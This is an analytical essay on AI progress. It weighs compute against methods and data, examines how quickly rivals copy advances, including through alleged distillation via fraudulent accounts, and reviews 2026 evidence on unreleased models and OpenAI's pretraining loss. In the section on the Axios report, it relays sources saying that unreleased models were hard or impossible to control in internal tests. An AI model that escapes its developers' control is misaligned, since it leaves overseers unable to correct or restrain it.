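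Compute and methods are also linked, because a developer may spend more on a training run after small experiments show that its new methods work. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that a regression will then attribute some of the benefit of the methods to compute. But the bias can go the other way, because a developer with better methods may need less compute to win.

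Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes from an earlier study of algorithmic progress, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less data (−0.5). Both estimates depend on how much he assumed developers differ. The developer effects in the Mertens study control for lasting differences between developers, but not for changes in a developer's methods from year to year.

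Developers also use compute to find new methods. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and final training runs cost much less. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more private methods, but a regression that counts only the compute in the final run leaves out the compute used for those experiments.

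The most important omission is probably reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models because they had no data on how much compute the models use while answering. When they included them, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor.

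Almost all the progress with reasoning models came after the sample ended. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let a developer match the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, although the saving varies a lot between benchmarks. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had introduced reasoning methods in its o1 model in September 2024 without explaining the model's training in detail. This is a clear case of a secretive developer making a large frontier advance through method rather than scale.

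The estimates also depend on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was worth 11 times the compute rather than 7.5, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold. Coding may be similar. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. So a developer with less compute can lead in a commercially valuable skill even if it trails on a broad test of knowledge.

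### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

So far we have treated compute and methods as separate causes whose effects we can add up. This works if a method improves results by the same factor at every scale, but some of the most important methods help more when a developer uses more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues removed individual methods from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most methods cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Together, the methods tested made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

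The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different, because its benefit grew with scale. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 times at a loss that small models can reach to 29 times at a lower loss that takes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the compute of 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
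| A better balance between model size and quantity of data | 3.7× |
| All other methods considered | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticises *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Another version of the paper, on the ICML conference website, put the total at 6,930×.

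Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that is as useful as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that adopts the method and then scales up gets most of the benefit only after scaling. We could attribute the gain to the method, since the extra compute would have achieved less without it, or to compute, since the method added little at the smaller scale. Both were necessary, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

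The 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute has the same ambiguity. By 2022 nearly all leading language models were transformers, so the 0.79 gain from ten times the compute already includes what the transformer adds at scale. In that sense, much of the frontier's progress came from a published method that became more useful as developers bought more chips. The regression also assumes that the gain from added compute is the same for every developer. If one developer had a secret method that made its models improve faster with scale, some of the benefit would look like a return to compute.

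It is also easy to mistake gains from scaling for new secret methods. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that keeps scaling up the same kind of transformer with no new ideas. They calculate that its methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

A method that helps only at large scale is hard for small organisations to discover, because it may look useless in any experiment they can afford. Large rivals are much more likely to discover it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that such methods become easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Keeping such a method secret may therefore hold universities and start-ups back for years, but give its owner only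 a short lead over another developer with as many chips.

### Data as a private advantage

Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, developers would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The designs of the two models don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks methods that save more compute at larger scales explain part of it, and better data explains much of the rest.

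Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separates the effect of data from that of other methods. Small models were trained on combinations of old and new public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data improved models as much as 12 times the compute would have, and the newest recipe as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so better data would help a developer whichever recipe it used.

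These figures probably understate the gains from better recipes in large models. Many design changes kept large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in a small experiment. The tests were also mostly easy multiple-choice questions. The experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written material, which developers keep private and spend heavily on.

Larger training runs also show the importance of data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series on how training choices affect what models learn, cites Nvidia's tests of three public datasets with the same training budget. The average score on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset, a bigger difference than the paper's own change to the architecture made. One likely reason is that the best dataset included rewritten text. Earlier papers in the series found that a model could read a fact 100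 times in the same words and still fail to use it to answer a question, but could use it after reading the fact in varied wordings.

Data is also easier to keep private than architecture. DeepSeek's report on V4, for example, is detailed except about its data. But the advantage from filtering public data may not last. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Small models did better when trained on carefully filtered text. But with a sample of 670 million tokens, models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions, because filtering had also removed useful information.

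Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on the full archive, about 240 trillion tokens, could give better results than training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is well over a thousand times what GPT-4.5 probably used, so good filters should remain valuable for some time.

The result also doesn't apply to data that isn't on the web. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated workplaces and software tasks in which models practise through reinforcement learning. A rival that knew exactly what these contained would still have to pay to build its own, unless it could get the same skills more cheaply by distilling a model trained on them.

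## How quickly rivals copy AI advances

In 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were usually four to eight months behind the best closed models on sale, depending on the test. The strongest came from Chinese companies with far less compute than the leading American developers. A capability can spread within months even if the training method behind it stays unpublished for years, because rivals may learn the method, find another way to get the same result, or train on the model's answers.

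### How an advance gets out

| Channel | What a rival gains | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moves | Working methods, and knowledge of which experiments failed | Weeks or months after the researcher arrives, plus a training run |
| Rumour | News that a project exists, and roughly what it is | Sometimes months before release |
| Proof that something works | A reason to spend compute on the idea | Immediate, followed by the work of rediscovery |
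| Public hints | The outline of a design | About four to seven months in the two cases below |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills, but not its training method | A day to redirect an existing operation, then time to collect answers and train |
| Theft | Code, documents or weights | Immediate for weights, months for methods |

These times are rough. Only the ones for public hints and distillation come from documented AI cases.

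Staff moves transfer the most detailed knowledge, and they help leaders as well as followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers often leave developers with more compute for those with less, such as OpenAI for Mistral AI, while others move in the opposite direction. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so leaders can usually outbid followers.

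Rivals learn much less from rumours. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some staff considered a breakthrough in reasoning. The report gave rivals a research direction about ten months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, but no method for building one.

Proof that something works can matter even without technical detail. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did it in 1954. A developer has many risky ideas and can test only a few at full scale, so knowing that one of them works is valuable.

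A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model at once, given enough chips, but learns little about how its developer trained it. Stolen documents can explain the methods, but the thief still has to build something with them. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and Google took more than a year to discover it. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Companies may never notice some thefts, so known cases don't show how common theft is.

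### AlphaFold 2

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind revealed its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures, but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a mainly academic team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to matching AlphaFold 2.

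By then the team knew the outline of DeepMind's design. AlphaFold 2 compared the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, used attention to find patterns, and produced the final shape directly instead of in separate stages. The model's last part was equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The team did not know the specific architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or DeepMind's training techniques, and had to work out its own.

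RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, on a measure where 100 is a perfect match. The outline was enough for the academics to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the unpublished details probably explain much of the remaining gap. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, but that estimate would be about four times higher if training ran mostly on the chips' faster matrix units. We therefore can't tell from it which method was more efficient.

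### OpenAI's o1

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it said the model's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. It did not disclose the algorithm, the practice problems or the rewards, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, about four months later. It had already published part of what it needed. In early 2024 it had described GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same problem several times and training strengthens the answers that beat the group's average. DeepSeek still had to find out which recipe worked at scale. It reported that rewarding correct final answers, with a simple check on format, was enough to produce long reasoning in a strong base model. It also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, but neither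 worked well.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Even if that tenfold difference is right, it does not measure the developers' relative skill, because R1's developers knew from the start that the approach would work and may have trained on other models' outputs.

Release dates can also exaggerate how long copying takes. Anthropic released its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than five months after o1 was announced. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho heard that Anthropic had reproduced the technique behind o1 within about two weeks of the announcement. This is hearsay, but plausible for a developer that already had the compute, the staff and a strong base model. If it is true, Anthropic spent most of those five months on something other than discovering the method.

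### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

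The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a less favourable result for the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. CAISI uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solve which tasks. On its scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

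| Models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's capability index | 4 months on average (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's overall tests | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's overall tests | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's cyber tests | About 4 months (CAISI) |
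| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months (Epoch AI) |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months (Epoch AI) |

Much of the disagreement about how far open models lag comes from whether developers could have trained on the tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, it scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 42% and 78%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about five times GLM-5.2's on the private one. The tests differ in other ways too, but prior exposure to the public test is a simpler explanation than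 GLM-5.2 being much worse at the skills PortBench measures, so the private figures deserve more weight.

The gap also looks larger in points than in months. Epoch AI found that the average four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index. By its count, the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace a rise of 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

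A model can lead on one test and still be far behind in other skills. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, overtook leading American models in a test of front-end coding (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly below the frontier in cyber skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The lag may also grow. Ahmed warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

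### The falling cost of matching an old model

Followers do not need as much compute as the leader used. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how fast the compute needed falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time, where a slope of −1 means that the compute needed falls tenfold in a year.

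The median slope across the different scores implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, and Scher's weighted average implies nearly 60-fold. At those rates, it halves every two to three months. An earlier study, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found a threefold annual fall. Scher's figures are higher partly because they include reasoning training and distillation. Including these is reasonable when estimating how quickly rivals catch up, but the figures do not measure how fast methods improve at the frontier.

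He checked the result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the compute and performed better. That fits the higher estimate well, although one pair of models is a weak test.

The slopes range from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. An inefficient model can produce a very steep slope if it is the first to reach a score. xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute, was the first in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got there about a week later with far less. That drop reflects Grok 3's inefficiency rather than a tenfold advance made in a week. A critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the higher estimate fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the objection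 but still considered the method unreliable.

The data also leave out closed models whose compute is unknown. If o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, as Scher thinks plausible, the compute needed to reach that level fell more slowly than he estimated. His critic expected such omissions to make the estimated fall too slow in most cases. Scher allowed for these problems in his forecast of a 20-fold fall over the following year, giving an 80% chance that the true figure would be between twofold and 200-fold.

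We can compare these rates with the measured lags. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and increases it about fourfold a year, the recent trend for notable models. If the requirement falls r-fold a year, the time the follower needs is

months to catch up = 12 × log(10) / log(4r)

This gives about seven months for r = 16, five months for r = 60 and eleven months for r = 3. The two faster rates fit the lags in the table better. The check is rough because both sets of figures rely on benchmark scores, and by the time the follower reaches the leader's earlier level, the leader has improved further.

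### Why copying does not close a tenfold compute gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that copying cannot make up for a difference this large, because the leaders copy too. A technique that doubles the efficiency of both leader and follower leaves a tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged. If only the follower's efficiency rises fourfold, the gap narrows to 2.5 times.

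Leading developers also learn from others. They read the academic literature, hire academics and can inspect open models. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese developers have made attention calculations about ten times simpler. DeepSeek publishes its designs, so American developers can use them too.

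Copying also takes time and money. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy what worked.

Ho's argument is convincing about a stable gap between developers that learn equally from each other. It is weaker when a single method gives as large an advantage as the compute gap does, as reasoning training may have done, and Ho does not rule out a follower overtaking the leaders with such a method. A secretive leader can also learn more from a follower that publishes than the follower learns from it, which would make the leader's position even safer than Ho's argument implies.

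### What distillation transfers

Distillation is the way of copying most likely to favour followers, because the leader has already paid to develop the capability. A follower can train its model on a strong model's answers. It can also have the strong model grade the answers of the model being trained, and use those grades as the reward for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 show how much can survive in a smaller model. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

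| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that across a broad range of skills distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Distilled models often know fewer facts, and a developer that wants strong reasoning in many settings still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

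In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It said it had identified them from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Ho uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give these totals:

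| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Programming, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Programming, use of tools, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |

DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so the Claude output MiniMax allegedly collected was easily large enough to matter. DeepSeek allegedly collected much less, and Claude's answers alone are unlikely to explain its progress. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek of harvesting outputs from OpenAI's models. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

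Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that restrict them, so it has an interest in making the accusation. In September 2026 three US security agencies also accused the same three developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, according to MeriTalk. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, Osmonbekov reports.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Neither side has published a measurement. ByteDance might offer a useful comparison, since it reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result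 (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026).

One developer can do little to stop distillation if its competitors sell models of similar quality. After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls, many Chinese companies turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A developer can do more to protect a capability that nobody else sells, because followers have no substitute to distil.

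### Time before release

All these lags start when a developer releases or announces something, so they leave out the time it used the advance privately. Followers may hold models back too, and the full delay is

time to copy = measured lag + leader's release lag − follower's release lag

Suppose a follower releases its system four months after the leader does. If the leader held its system for six months before release and the follower held its own for one, the follower was nine months behind. R1's delay behind o1 is four months if counted from o1's announcement, but about 14 months if counted from the first reports of Q*. DeepMind had used AlphaFold 2 to make its contest predictions by the summer of 2020, about a year before RoseTTAFold was published.

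If a developer never releases a model, outsiders cannot distil it, test it or look for hints in how it behaves. If the developer also keeps quiet about it, rivals can learn that the approach works, or how, only through staff moves, rumour or theft. The developer might still expose some of the capability by selling a smaller model trained on the hidden one's outputs, because rivals could distil the smaller model.

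## The gap between internal and public AI models in 2026

Outsiders rarely learn how far a developer's private models are ahead of its public ones. But between October and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed an unusual amount about their unreleased models and how training had been going, so outsiders could check how much they had missed.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that nobody outside the company could use. They form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made some progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking computation. That is modest for research mathematics, so OpenAI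 does not seem to have spent heavily on each problem.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project (2026), which promotes computer-checked mathematics, counted proof code that a computer can check in about 45% of the papers. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

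On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mills reports that Alpöge found it with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

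Proofs are unusually good evidence about hidden models because outsiders can verify them without access to the model. They are weaker evidence of how far a hidden model is ahead of public ones. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end, and an expert with a public model might also have made substantial progress. But mathematicians everywhere had public models and good reason to try them on famous problems, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open. To measure the gap properly, someone would have to give the best public model OpenAI's 4,000 problems and the same three hours.

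### The Axios report

On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

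The report is hard to dismiss because of the number of sources and because they came from two competing companies. But "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and people who are alarmed by a model are more likely to talk to a journalist than people who think it is a routine improvement.

The companies did not deny holding models back. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work. The release lag can therefore grow for reasons other than hiding methods from rivals, but forecasters still see the models later.

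### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released more precise evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. (He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, as a later section discusses.) The figures show competitors how well OpenAI's methods worked, but not what those methods were.

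OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. A model reads the code and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

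where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the correct token at position i. We can turn the result back into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) by taking e to the power of minus the log-perplexity. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026):

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
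|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences matter. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so an improvement in the average has to come largely from the hard ones, where the model must infer what the code is meant to do.

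The loss curve did not fall steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining, with the exception of GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model's loss was lower still.

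METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could range from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

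If the faster rate continues, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the old rate.

Outsiders who believed in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were mostly right about the models they could see. By early 2026 that belief was wrong, but OpenAI did not publish the figures that showed this until nine months later.

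### Falling loss and capability scores

METR found no sudden acceleration in either its own capability index or Epoch AI's, Techkoll reports. If base models had suddenly started to improve seven times as fast, we would expect scores on capability tests to have risen faster too.

Anthropic's figures help explain this. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to Techkoll, he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised models' scores on Epoch AI's index while hardly changing their loss.

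*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone who saw only the loss curve would have missed this difference, which equals more than a year of progress at the frontier if the scores are from Epoch AI's index.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models is not explained by lower loss. He measured the base-model loss of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a line predicting a model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the model's release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with a range of 35–75%) would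 have happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models, whose developers spend far more on reinforcement learning.

METR hypothesised on 5 December that the indexes show no break because models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mostly in this respect in 2024 and 2025 and mostly in pretraining in 2026, so the indexes would show steady progress even though its source changed.

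This can only be right if gains from reinforcement learning, the other source of progress, slowed in 2026. Otherwise, the fall in loss should have added to those gains and made the indexes rise faster. Alternatively, the indexes may be missing improvements among the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR said in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A third possibility is that the loss figures exaggerate the improvement.

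### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might come from OpenAI testing its models only on code, because developers have put more code into their recent training data. Training on more code makes a model better at predicting code, but not necessarily better at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation, but notes that OpenAI acknowledged how small the test set was.

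Ivanov's data count somewhat against Ord's suggestion. He measured loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and his main result hardly changed. But none of the models he tested came from OpenAI, which may have shifted towards code more sharply than their developers did.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for it. Suppose a passage of code takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. A model using the old tokenizer with a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 910 on the passage. An equally good model using the new tokenizer would have the same total loss over 950 tokens, or about 0.96 per token, so it would look worse.

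An error of this kind would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and later models. If the loss really fell by an extra 0.05 over the three years before 2026, the earlier rate was about 0.04 a year rather than 0.022, and the acceleration shrinks from seven times to about four. The 5% difference in token count is hypothetical, but it shows that a small correction to the slow fall in loss before 2026 changes the ratio a lot. The tokenizer cannot explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed it again.

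OpenAI could settle most of this by testing the same 13 models on several kinds of text and reporting loss per character, which does not depend on the tokenizer. My best guess is that the acceleration is real but smaller than sevenfold.

### More compute, or two years of delayed work

Some of the fall must come from larger training runs. On the loss curve from the first section, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, the loss falls each year by roughly

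(L − c) × |b| × ln g

where g is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. The fall depends on the logarithm of g, so if L − c stays about the same, a fall seven times as fast requires g⁷ instead of g.

If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing fourfold a year before 2026, its growth would have had to jump to about 16,000-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the jump would have had to be to about 17-fold, which a company could manage for a year by combining a much larger training run with better methods. The slower figure is more plausible, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had been spending its growing stock of chips on other things.

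Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws imply a slowdown. As a model's loss L approaches the floor c, L − c shrinks, so each further doubling of compute reduces the loss by less. The surprise is smaller if OpenAI had barely been scaling up its base models beforehand.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the jump. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model, codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually think the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up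 with chips it already had.

Two details support this account. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from early 2025, so part of the decline only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, and its decline seems to have accelerated less clearly than OpenAI's. If new tools had simply made everyone's research faster, Anthropic's decline should have accelerated about as much. METR thinks the flatness of OpenAI's earlier curve may explain part of the difference, although the two companies used different test data and their figures are not directly comparable.

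If gw is right, the loss curve is less alarming as a sign of what comes next, because OpenAI can only gain from the backlog once. But that would also mean OpenAI had as much as two years of pretraining research that no released model fully reflected, so an outsider who judged its methods by its products in 2025 would have badly underestimated them.

Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help most in separating these explanations. If all 13 models lie on one smooth curve, compute explains the fall, but if the 2026 models lie well below the curve, better methods or data do. To distinguish delayed work from faster research, we would also need to know when OpenAI discovered the methods in its 2026 models, but not what those methods are.

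### Faster research with AI help

AI systems may also have sped up the research. Better data has been a large source of pretraining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) relay Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could do much of the work of improving data by trial and error. They could filter a dataset in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep whichever works best.

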